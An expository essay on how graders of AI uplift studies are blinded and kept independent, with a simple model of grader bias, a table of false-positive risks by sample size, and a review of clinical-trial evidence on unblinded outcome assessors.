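# Blinding, Independence and Conflicts of Interest Among Graders of AI Uplift Studies

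## How uplift studies are graded and why the grader matters

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance at a task. Researchers randomly divide participants into two or more groups, called arms, and give everyone the same task. Participants in the AI arm may use the AI system, while those in the control arm use other tools, usually internet search. A person, a machine or another AI model then scores each participant's work. The difference between the arms' average scores is the estimate of uplift, meaning the improvement that access to the AI caused. With enough participants, random assignment spreads talent and experience about evenly across the arms, so a difference larger than luck would explain must come either from the AI or from some other difference in how the researchers treated the arms after assignment, including how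 they scored the work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial of this kind, run in a working laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked on a series of biology tasks. Of these, 77 could use the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, while 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) finished the core tasks, so the trial's main measure showed no uplift. The AI arm did better on one individual task, by 68.8% to 55.3%, but the gap fell just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

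Uplift studies are usually randomised trials. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies, 15 of which were randomised controlled trials (RCTs) with at least two arms. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The meaning of "uplift" is less settled. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for such trials, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses the term for help given to malicious users, while OpenAI has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next. Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

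AI developers run uplift studies to help decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict release. The system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 describes how the company makes this decision. Subject-matter experts write up the findings, including those from uplift trials, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer determines what the findings mean for the company's assessment of risk. Anthropic has a lower threshold for significant help with known biological and chemical weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published that September, treated the model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift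 trials* (2025) listed one uplift trial by Anthropic, graded by the consultancy Deloitte, and none by six other developers.

### Three ways to arrive at a score

The simplest score is an instrument reading, which doesn't depend on a grader's expectations about AI. For one task in the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants handed in living cells, and an automated counter measured how many there were and what share was alive. An answer key for multiple-choice questions also leaves little room for a grader's expectations. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions in five of its eight task sets and found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate overall as novices with internet search alone.

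Even here, some human judgement remains, because somebody has to choose the pass mark. Hong and colleagues lowered theirs for one task after the study had ended. They did so before they learned who belonged to which arm, so readers have less reason to worry that they made the change to favour one arm.

In many studies, participants produce a document, and an expert scores it against a rubric, a written list of criteria and points. In one of the trials of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol, which graders marked on a 96-point rubric. The rubric included 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. Anthropic reports that protocols written with the new model contained 4.3 critical failures on average, and those written with the older Claude Opus 4.6 contained 6.6. Graders working this way score each item without estimating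 uplift, which is calculated later by subtracting one arm's results from the other's. Some rubric items are nearly mechanical, but others may ask whether the writer has explained a step well enough for it to work. On those items, a grader who expects competent work may mentally fill in a missing detail that a grader who expects poor work would mark as an error. If graders had overlooked one critical failure per protocol in only one arm, the difference of 2.3 failures would have changed by more than two fifths.

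An expert can also estimate directly how much the AI helped, instead of subtracting a control group's score. More than a dozen specialists worked with Claude Mythos Preview and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and a 4 meant rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give. Because there is no control arm, the expert has to imagine how the same work would have gone without the model. Anthropic says it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, which makes the comparison harder because an expert in 2026 has to reconstruct those tools from memory.

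Anthropic had decided that a median of 2 or more on these ratings would be a meaningful signal for the lower threshold, and that ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts (and no fewer than three people) would be one for the higher. The median was exactly 2, with two biology experts giving a 3 and nobody giving a 4. Raters can disagree widely about the same model. Anthropic reports that two chemistry experts found a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3 on the scale, while another gave it a 0. Each expert rated scenarios they had developed with the model, so some of that gap may reflect different sessions rather than different standards, and direct ratings give no way to separate the two.

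In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) urges readers of AI safety evaluations to ask what an evaluation measured and which claims the measurement supports. A cell count measures cells, a rubric score measures an expert's reading of a document, and a direct rating measures an expert's opinion of a tool. A grader's expectations can hardly affect a cell count, but they can affect a rubric score at every borderline item. In a direct rating, they are hard to separate from the answer itself, because the expert's beliefs about the model are a large part of what the rating is meant to capture. An error caused by those expectations would therefore be harder to notice, though this does not prove that any particular rating is wrong.

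Instruments may not suit every study, because they measure only what someone has found a way to instrument, which is often narrower than the question at stake. Batalis points out that picking a capital city from four options is different evidence from naming it unprompted. Similarly, a high score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of whether a person could plan months of work. Developers are also running out of objective tests that their newest models do not already pass. Anthropic acknowledges in the Claude Mythos Preview card that its judgements of capability "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". The more developers rely on such judgements, the more a threshold decision depends on who the graders are and what they know.

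### Random assignment, concealment and blinding

Clinical researchers have long-standing precautions against expectations of this kind, several of which are easy to mix up. In random assignment, chance decides who goes into which arm. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, an independent statistician did this with a program that drew on a public source of random numbers. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only some participants. Ten people without a science background instead switched between working with and without AI on successive tasks, following a fixed rule. This has the advantage that each person serves as their own comparison, but anyone who knows the rule can predict which condition comes next.

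Allocation concealment keeps the people who enrol participants from foreseeing the next assignment, and it is needed only until the participant has been assigned. Even a randomly drawn list of arms is not concealed if it is pinned to the office wall. A recruiter who sees that the next place is in the AI arm can hold it for a promising candidate. Hong and colleagues prevented this by keeping the allocation table from study staff.

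Blinding keeps people from learning which arm of a study a participant, or a piece of work, belongs to. In a drug trial, patients can be blinded by giving the control arm a placebo, an inert tablet that looks like the real one. AI uplift studies have no equivalent, because a participant who types a question and receives a competent answer knows which arm they are in, as does a participant with no assistant to ask. Zhang and colleagues state that "no placebo for LLM treatment exists", and the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described blinding participants as often infeasible.

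The nearest substitutes are imperfect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control arm a placeholder interface with the same layout but the AI features disabled. This prevents the effect of a better screen design from being mistaken for an effect of the AI, but participants can still tell that the AI is missing. Researchers could also give one arm a stronger assistant than the other and not tell anyone which they had. That might work for a while, but it would measure the stronger model's gain over the weaker one rather than over internet search.

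Participants know whether they are using AI, which may change how hard they try or how far they trust what they read. Whether this expectancy effect, as psychologists call it, is a flaw depends on the research question. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can treat it as a distortion to minimise or as a natural part of how people use AI. The latter view seems reasonable for a study of real-world risk, since real users also know what they are using. A grader's expectations, however, change the score without changing the work, and they have no counterpart outside the study.

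Graders are much easier to blind than participants because they need to see only the finished work. Hong and colleagues blinded the staff who assessed samples, and Zhang and colleagues labelled participants' written answers using language models that had no information about the study arm. Direct ratings of uplift are an exception, because an expert who must say how much an AI system helped has to know that one was used, even if the work is anonymised. In another Claude Mythos Preview trial, all ten participants had the model, and outside experts judged, among other things, how much it had uplifted each plan.

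### Blinding and independence

Blinding concerns what a grader knows, whereas a grader is independent if the developer under assessment does not control their selection, pay, instructions or freedom to publish. A grader who is not independent may have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, professional or personal stake that could influence their judgement, whether or not it does. *Principles and Guidelines* covers blinding and independence in separate items, one on reporting who was blind in each role and another on disclosing funding and conflicts of interest, including free access to the model from its developer.

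Blinding and independence can exist without each other. For example, a developer's own biologist who scores anonymous plans, shuffled across arms, is blind but not independent. The trial by Hong and colleagues slightly resembles this case. Its assessors were blind, but one of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board and no authority over the design.

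An evaluator can also be independent without being blinded, as in the evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 by METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. This was not an uplift study, but METR worked under an unpaid agreement and knew whose model it was testing. Its independence was limited, since Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text.

A study with blind graders can still need independent ones, because developers do not always judge results by the difference between arms. In the 96-point trial, Anthropic's benchmark for a notable result was a fixed average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures in the group with the model. Blinding stops a grader from favouring one arm but does not correct for leniency, the tendency to mark all work high or low. A blind grader who marked every protocol severely could keep the AI arm from reaching the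 benchmark without changing the gap between the arms.

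## How a grader's knowledge changes the measured uplift

A grader may score the same work differently if they believe the participant used AI. The effect on a study's result depends on the size of that shift and on how much more often graders hold this belief about participants in one arm than in the other. A simple model separates these two factors.

### A model of a biased score

Suppose that every score is the sum of three parts:

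score = true quality + *c* + *b* (only if the grader believes the work was AI-assisted)

True quality is the score that an accurate grader with no opinion about the arm would give. The grader's leniency, *c*, applies to all work alike, and *b* is the number of points that the belief adds. Either can be negative. Now let *p₁* be the share of work in the AI arm that graders believe was AI-assisted, and *p₀* the share in the control arm. If *Q₁* and *Q₀* are the two arms' average true quality, the average scores are:

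AI arm: *Q₁* + *c* + *b* × *p₁*

control arm: *Q₀* + *c* + *b* × *p₀*

Subtracting one from the other gives:

measured uplift = (*Q₁* − *Q₀*) + *b*(*p₁* − *p₀*)

Leniency raises or lowers scores in both arms equally, so it cancels out, leaving the true uplift plus a bias. When graders know every participant's arm, *p₁* is 1 and *p₀* is 0, so the bias equals *b*. Under a perfect blind, graders may still suspect that some work involved AI, but they suspect it equally often in both arms, so the bias is zero. Most real blinds probably fall between these cases, which fits the advice in *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) to treat blinding as a matter of degree. If graders think that 80% of the AI arm's work and 40% of the control arm's was AI-assisted, the bias is 0.4*b*.

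The formula depends on what graders believe, whether or not they are right. If graders believed that everybody used AI, every score would shift but the difference between the arms would stay the same. Bang (2016), in *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*, found the same thing with a closely related model, in which patients' beliefs about their treatment distort the outcomes they report. In one set of simulated trials, patients who thought they had the treatment over-reported by an average of 0.2 standard deviations, and those who thought they had the control under-reported by as much, which makes *b* equal to 0.4. When 60% of the treatment arm and 20% of the control arm believed they had the treatment, the formula gives a bias of 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.16, which matches the simulations. When most patients in both arms believed they had the treatment, the bias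 was zero.

Bang also shows that the simple version fails if a belief multiplies a score instead of adding a fixed amount to it. If graders give 10% extra to any work they think is AI-assisted, and they think this about half the work in each arm, a true difference of 1 point becomes 1.05 even though the blind is perfect. This bias is small and disappears when there is no true uplift, so it is a minor concern compared with an open failure of blinding.

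A more practical weakness is that the model assumes the work reaches the grader unaltered. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* gives the example of a blind committee that judges medical events from summaries written by a researcher who knows each patient's arm. In an uplift study, a staff member who knew participants' arms and shortened or tidied their answers could favour one arm in the same way, and blinding the graders would not correct this.

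A biologist who has learned that AI-written protocols often contain plausible steps that do not work may mark down any protocol known to come from the AI arm. This could bring the scores closer to the truth, but the study is supposed to find out how good AI-assisted work is, and the biologist would be scoring it partly on past experience, probably with an older model. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that peer reviewers who have doubts about AI's part in the research should check the work itself. A study can keep the benefit of the biologist's experience by asking graders to look for the same kind of error in every protocol, whichever arm it came from.

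### Why a larger study does not remove the bias

Consider a study scored on a 10-point scale, where scores within each arm have a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of them lie within 2 points of the arm's average. Let *b* be 0.5, or a quarter of a standard deviation. This value is assumed, but it is close to the average exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations that *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports for unblinded assessors using subjective scales. If graders know the arm in every case and the AI has no effect, the study will on average report an uplift of 0.5 points.

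The risk of mistaking this bias for a real effect depends on the standard error, which is the typical distance by which chance moves an estimate from its long-run average. For two arms of *n* people each, the standard error is 2 × √(2/*n*). With 25 people per arm it is about 0.57, which is larger than the bias, and with 250 it is about 0.18. The last column below gives the chance that such a study finds a statistically significant uplift, at the usual 5% level, when none exists.

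| People per arm | Standard error | Bias divided by standard error | Chance of a false "significant" uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.57 | 0.9 | about 14% |
| 55 | 0.38 | 1.3 | about 25% |
| 250 | 0.18 | 2.8 | about 80% |
| 2,500 | 0.06 | 8.8 | almost certain |

The study in the second row is about the size of the median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues. Bias is hard to distinguish from noise in a small study, but in a large one it can look like a real effect. With 250 people per arm, a typical 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.15 to 0.85 and exclude the true value of zero. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, but about half of the studies with 250 people per arm would still pass that test.

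Luijendijk, Page and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing risk of bias*, explain why a larger sample compensates for random errors in measuring an outcome but not for errors that depend on the study arm. Random errors push individual scores up and down, which widens the confidence interval without moving its centre, and adding participants narrows it again. Errors that depend on the arm move the centre, so adding participants gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

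A statistician also cannot easily subtract the bias afterwards, because that would require knowing *b* as well as *p₁* and *p₀*. Researchers can ask graders to guess the arms, but they cannot learn from the guesses how far each belief moved a score. Monaghan and colleagues say that no analysis can reliably correct this sort of bias once it is in the data.

In a trial similar to the example, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet. The participants were 50 experts and 50 students, with about 25 of each per arm. Human experts graded the answers from 1 to 10 and could not see which came from the AI arm. The AI raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the expert participants and 0.25 among the students, but neither increase was statistically significant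 after correction for multiple comparisons. If the graders had known which answers came from the AI arm, a *b* of 0.5 would have been more than half the size of the experts' uplift and twice the size of the students'. When effects are this small, blinding is worthwhile even if graders are only slightly biased.

### More graders and closer agreement

Researchers often ask several experts to score each piece of work and average the scores. This reduces the effect of one grader's mistakes and quirks, but if every grader adds half a point to work they believe is AI-assisted, the average for that work also rises by half a point.

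Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates how much bias a panel can remove by averaging its graders' scores. Averaging doesn't reduce bias that all graders share, and it reduces biases that differ between graders only to the extent that those biases are independent. If *k* graders have biases that correlate at *r*, averaging their scores removes bias about as well as averaging the scores of *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent graders. Twelve graders who trained alike, with a correlation of 0.9, are equivalent to about 1.1 independent graders by this measure, yet averaging shrinks their random error to 0.29 of a single grader's. The panel's scores therefore look much steadier than one person's but are almost as biased.

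In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this kind of overlap among AI judges. Nine language models from seven developers decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Because the models tended to make the same mistakes, their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Independent judges of the same ability would almost never all give the same wrong answer. Human experts may overlap less, but a panel from one small field, reading the same news about a new model, could easily share a view of it.

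For the same reason, close agreement between graders cannot show that they are unbiased. A common measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real or perceived differences between pieces of work rather than from disagreement between graders. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests a minimum of 0.70. A bias that the graders share can raise this correlation, and a larger bias can raise it more. Suppose two graders in the example have a correlation of exactly 0.70, then both learn which arm each piece came from and add half a point to every piece from the AI arm. They disagree as much as before, but the scores now differ slightly more between pieces, so the correlation rises to about 0.705. If they each added 2 points, it would rise to 0.76.

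Repeating the grading also fails to show whether a grader's knowledge biases the ratings. Leysen and colleagues had six AI reviewers rate 150 research papers twice, changing only the authors' statement about how they had used AI. When asked for only a rating, the two most consistent reviewers changed their rating of an identical version in just 5% and 6% of cases. Yet both gave significantly lower ratings when the statement credited an AI agent with running the experiments.

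Agreement between graders is still worth measuring, because low agreement means noisy scores and can reveal that one grader knows which arm each participant was in while another does not. But to detect a belief that all the graders share, researchers need to compare their scores with those of graders who don't hold it, such as a blind panel scoring the same work.

### The bias can run in either direction

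In the formula, *b* can be positive or negative. Luijendijk and colleagues point out that an assessor with high expectations of a new treatment may record better results, and one with low expectations worse results. A grader who has read that AI makes dangerous expertise widely available may expect an AI-assisted plan to be sound and give its vague steps the benefit of the doubt. A grader who has seen many fluent, confident answers turn out to be wrong may read the same steps as bluff.

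Experiments that change only the label on a text have found both large and negligible effects. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people choosing between passages picked the AI-written one 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped, so they chose a passage almost 14 percentage points less often when they believed it was AI-written. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers' average ratings of short stories were 4.72 with a human label and 4.52 with an AI label, a difference that chance could easily explain. Stories with no label scored lowest, at 4.37.

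A grader's ratings also seem to depend on how much of the work the grader credits to the AI. Leysen and colleagues found no significant change in any reviewer's ratings when authors said that AI had helped with writing, code or research. When authors said that AI had done everything, all six reviewers lowered their ratings, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In an uplift study, one participant may ask the AI two questions while another pastes in its whole answer, so one grader could shift scores by quite different amounts within the same arm. In that case, *b* in the formula is the average shift.

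These experiments used stories, literary passages and conference papers, and the reviewers of the conference papers were AI systems. The results make a negative *b* plausible but do not establish its size, or even its sign, among biologists scoring a laboratory plan. A developer therefore cannot assume that unblinded grading errs on the side of caution.

The two signs lead to different mistakes at a capability threshold. A positive *b* inflates the measured uplift and may persuade a developer to add safeguards the model does not need. Safeguards can prevent researchers with legitimate projects from getting useful help. For Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic uses automated filters and restricts access to biology capabilities that have both beneficial and harmful uses. A negative *b* hides uplift, so the developer may release a dangerous model without enough protection.

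OpenAI argued in its GPT-4 study that missing a real risk could be much worse than raising a false alarm. On that view, graders who distrust AI are a greater danger than graders who are impressed by it. This does not justify choosing impressed graders to add a margin of safety, because nobody would know how large the margin was. A developer who wants one can instead set a lower bar for action and say so, which lets outsiders see how large the margin is.

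A biased score does not always affect which protections a developer applies. Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the company's lower threshold but applied the corresponding protections anyway, so an inflated trial result would not have changed that decision. Grading errors matter more at the higher threshold, which Anthropic concluded the model had not crossed.

### Comparing the arms or clearing a fixed bar

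Leniency cancels only if researchers subtract one arm's average score from the other's and the graders were equally lenient with both arms. Researchers can achieve equal leniency by having the same people score a shuffled mixture of work from the two arms. If they compare a new trial with an older one, leniency cancels only if the graders were equally lenient in both trials.

If an AI arm has a true average of 7, a control arm has a true average of 6, and the graders add 1 point to every score, the averages become 8 and 7, and the measured uplift is still 1. But if the developer's test is whether the AI arm averages at least 8, the answer changes from no to yes. Arbuzov describes the same contrast in selection systems, where moving every candidate's score by the same amount keeps the ranking the same but changes how many candidates meet a preset cutoff.

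Leniency varied widely among Leysen and colleagues' reviewers. One reviewer gave an average rating of 3.95 and another 8.43 for the same 150 papers, all presented with a statement that the authors had used no AI. The share of papers rated "weak accept" or better ranged from 7% to 99%. With a fixed rating threshold, those differences would have produced different verdicts, but comparing each reviewer with itself could still measure the effect of changing the statement.

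A control arm does not solve the problem if researchers count how many people in each arm reach a threshold. OpenAI did this in a secondary analysis, using 8 out of 10 as its level of concern. In the example with true averages of 7 and 6, and assuming bell-shaped scores, about 31% of the AI arm and 16% of the control arm deserve an 8 or more. One point of leniency raises these shares to 50% and 31%, which widens the gap from 15 percentage points to 19. Leniency also distorts ratios. Averages of 6 and 4 give a ratio of 1.5, but adding one point to each lowers it to 1.4.

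Using a fixed bar also reintroduces *b*. The AI arm's average score is *Q₁* + *c* + *b* × *p₁*, and nothing from the control arm offsets the last two terms. Even a perfectly blind grader who suspects AI in half of all the work adds half of *b* to the average. In Anthropic's ten-person trial with no control arm, the full *b* could enter every judgement. The company would have counted a single plan as notable if graders found it both substantially uplifted and credible enough to carry out. No plan met that standard, but under this test a few generous opinions about one plan could have decided the result.

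A grader's knowledge matters more when scores are close to the threshold. In Anthropic's 96-point trial, the group with Claude Mythos Preview missed the threshold by an average of 2.5 critical failures per protocol. Severe grading alone could explain the miss only if graders had recorded an average of more than 2.5 non-existent failures per protocol, which is hard to believe. The median expert rating of the same model was exactly at the threshold, which left no margin for grading bias.

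The effect of disclosure on acceptances depends on how many scores are near the acceptance threshold, as well as on the average shift in scores. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, and disclosed for one accepted paper at a time that an AI agent had run its experiments. One reviewer's ratings fell by 0.48 points on average, and it rejected 16 percentage points more of these papers than it would have on a second reading without the disclosure. Another's ratings fell by only 0.19 points, yet it rejected 18 percentage points more.

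Blinding protects the comparison between arms, but a fixed threshold needs other safeguards. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers register their scoring criteria before collecting data, hold calibration sessions so that graders apply the rubric consistently, and check whether graders become stricter or more lenient over time. Researchers can also test whether a conclusion holds at a different threshold. OpenAI chose a threshold of 8, although in principle only a 10 meant that a participant had completed the task. It got similar results when it repeated the analysis with a threshold of 7. Higher thresholds gave little information because so few participants scored 9 or 10 on most tasks.

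## What clinical trials show about unblinded assessors

Clinical researchers have measured the shift in a score caused by an assessor's belief about the arm (*b* in the model above). The most direct way is to have two people assess the same patients, one who knows which treatment each patient received and one who does not. The other way is to compare trials that blinded their assessors with similar trials that did not. Studies that used two assessors for the same patients have found a sizeable bias on average, while some large comparisons between trials have found almost none.

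### The same patients, assessed twice

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) reviewed trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes/no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Usable results came from 21 trials, mostly of surgery or other procedures, with 4,391 patients in total. For each trial, the researchers calculated the treatment's effect twice, once from each set of judgements.

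Hróbjartsson and colleagues expressed the effect as an odds ratio. The odds of failure in a group are the number of patients who did not recover divided by the number who did, and the odds ratio is the treatment group's odds divided by the control group's. A value below 1 favours the treatment. Suppose blinded assessors find unhealed wounds in 40 of 100 treated patients and 50 of 100 controls. The odds ratio is (40/60) ÷ (50/50), or 0.67. If unblinded assessors find only 30 unhealed wounds among the treated patients and agree about the controls, their odds ratio is 0.43. The "ratio of odds ratios" is then 0.43 ÷ 0.67, or 0.64, which is also the average across the 21 trials. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were therefore 36% lower on average. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.43 to 0.96, so the average exaggeration could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 57%.

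A companion review by the same group pooled 16 trials (2,854 patients) that scored outcomes, such as the severity of an illness, on a scale. It found the average exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations cited earlier, and *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives the interval as 0.06 to 0.40. On the 10-point scale in the earlier example, that range is a bias of 0.12 to 0.8 points. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, note that the group's reviews found exaggerations of 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome. The 68% figure is for rating scales, and it is so high partly because the treatments had modest effects, averaging about a third of a standard deviation according to the blinded assessors.

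The third type of outcome is the time until something happens, such as a disease getting worse. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) compared hazard ratios, which show how quickly the event occurs in one arm relative to the other, from unblinded and blinded assessors. In trials with a standard control group, the unblinded hazard ratio was on average 0.73 times the blinded one (interval 0.57 to 0.93). At that ratio, a treatment that had no effect according to blinded assessors would appear to unblinded assessors to slow the disease by 27%.

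*Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, updates this work and covers 66 trials with 9,451 patients. Its pooled ratio of odds ratios is 0.71, which means that unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 29% on average. The bias was larger in trials of non-drug treatments.

A few errors can produce a bias of this size. In the 2012 review, changing the verdict on a median of 2.5 patients per trial, or 3% of those assessed, would have removed the difference between blinded and unblinded results. In one trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, two patients out of 140 were enough. Uplift studies that count how many participants complete a task are just as sensitive. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only one more person finished the core tasks in the control arm than in the AI arm. Two generous decisions in the AI arm,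 which unblinded assessors might have made, would have put that arm ahead.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues also report that unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than blinded assessors in both groups, 18% fewer among controls and 35% fewer among treated patients. The reduction among controls resembles general leniency, and the additional reduction among treated patients distorted the comparison. Blinded and unblinded assessors still agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial with data on agreement.

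The results suggest but do not establish that bias is greater when the outcome requires more judgement, as one would expect. The ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped and a formal test found no significant trend. The bias also did not clearly depend on how involved the assessor was in the trial, which the reviewers used as a rough guide to how much the assessor wanted the treatment to work. With only 21 trials, the reviewers could easily have missed either relationship.

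Even this design does not fully isolate the effect of the assessor's knowledge. In a trial of a cosmetic filler, unblinded clinicians inspected patients' faces while blinded evaluators looked at photographs. If photographs conceal some real improvement, the blinded evaluators will find a smaller difference between the arms even if the clinicians are unbiased. All 21 trials had at least one possible problem of this sort, though the reviewers found no clear sign that these problems explained the result.

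### Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones

Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, so most researchers have compared different trials. They usually start from meta-analyses, each of which pools trials of similar treatments for the same condition. Within each meta-analysis, they compare the trials that blinded assessors with those that did not, then average the differences across meta-analyses.

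*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combined four studies of this kind and found practically no effect (ratio of odds ratios 1.01, interval 0.90 to 1.13). However, those studies mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones such as death, which an assessor's hopes can hardly alter, so any bias in the subjective outcomes would have been diluted. The review also examined double blinding, in which participants and staff are both blind. Trials without it exaggerated effects on subjective outcomes (ratio 0.77, interval 0.61 to 0.93) but not on deaths (1.07, interval 0.78 to 1.48). This is consistent with dilution, although it cannot separate the effect of assessors' expectations from that of patients' expectations.

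The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), is harder to explain away. It started with 1,042 systematic reviews of medical evidence published by Cochrane. Its analysis of assessors used only subjective outcomes and covered 397 trials in 46 meta-analyses. Half of the trials were blinded. The ratio was again 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. It was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, the reverse of what one would expect, but these intervals were too wide to support any trend. The researchers, several of whom had worked on the earlier reviews, called the lack of a major average effect surprising.

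MetaBLIND and the 2012 review conflict less than their averages suggest, because their intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96. An average exaggeration of 4% to 14% is compatible with both. MetaBLIND is still evidence against an average as large as 36%, at least for the kinds of trial it covered.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled both kinds of evidence. For yes/no outcomes, the ratio was 0.82 (interval 0.71 to 0.96) in comparisons between trials and 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) within trials. They rated the first result as low-certainty, meaning that the truth may be substantially different, and the second as moderate. The two averages are close, so MetaBLIND's result now differs from other comparisons between trials as well as from the within-trial studies. But the only estimate they had that accounted for other features of trial design was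 MetaBLIND's, which was 1.04. Their within-trial figure also includes a study of how doctors and central reviewers read cancer scans, so it is not a simple update of the 2012 figure.

### Why the two designs can disagree

Trials that blind their assessors tend to differ from other trials in other ways too. In MetaBLIND, they had three times the odds of concealing allocation properly. Careful trials often report smaller effects, so such differences would normally make a lack of blinding look worse than it is. Differences that work in the opposite direction could hide a real bias. For example, Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials imitating everyday practice, with a broad mix of patients and little control over whether they follow the treatment, may find weaker effects and also be less likely to blind. If unblinded assessors multiplied the odds ratio by 0.8 and these looser conditions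 multiplied it by 1.25, the two would cancel. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened, but a comparison between trials cannot rule it out.

Researchers may also misclassify trials as blinded or unblinded. Kahan and colleagues examined 125 trials in leading medical journals that were at least partly unblinded and needed someone to assess the main outcome. Just over half did not report whether the assessor was blind. The MetaBLIND team wrote to the investigators on 54 trials and received 28 replies, but they counted a trial as probably unblinded if its report mentioned no blinding or placebo. Some of those trials may have had blind assessors, and some assessors described as blind may have worked out the treatment. Both errors make the groups more alike and move the ratio towards 1. Leaving out the trials with unclear status did not change the result. The team had planned a stricter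 comparison of definitely blinded with definitely unblinded trials, but too few meta-analyses contained both.

The within-trial evidence may overstate the usual bias because of selection, since researchers may pay for two sets of assessors when they already suspect that one set will be biased. Selection could also cause MetaBLIND to miss bias, because it had to exclude any topic on which every trial was blinded, and those may be the topics where researchers consider blinding most important.

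An average near 1 can also hide biases in different directions. Among the 21 trials in the 2012 review, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Some of that spread is chance, since many of the trials were small. But Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn that nobody can safely predict the size or direction of the bias in a particular trial, and they advise against using their average as a correction factor.

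Within-trial evidence is the better guide for an uplift study because it addresses whether the same work would have received a different score from a grader who knew the arm. MetaBLIND gives good reason to doubt that the typical shift is as large as the early reviews suggested. It gives weaker reason to stop blinding, which it recommends keeping wherever feasible.

### Applying the results to uplift studies

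Rubric scores resemble subjective clinical ratings, but rubric items, like clinical outcomes, vary in how much they leave to judgement. MetaBLIND gave heart rate the lowest of three subjectivity scores, surgical wound infection the middle one and a depression rating the highest. A rubric item on whether a plan includes a particular step is probably closer to the wound infection, while one on whether the plan would work is closer to the depression rating. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also cite signs of observer bias outside clinical trials, in special education, forensic science and the assessment of candidates for surgical training.

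Trials of psychological therapy are the closest clinical parallel, because people who receive therapy know it, just as participants in an uplift study know whether they have an AI system. O’Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed 52 such trials from leading psychiatry journals. Researchers reported that assessors were blind in 44 of them, including all 18 trials whose main outcome was an assessor's rating. Researchers in this field evidently do not treat participants' knowledge as a reason to let assessors know too. However, only 27 of the 44 reports described how the assessors stayed blind.

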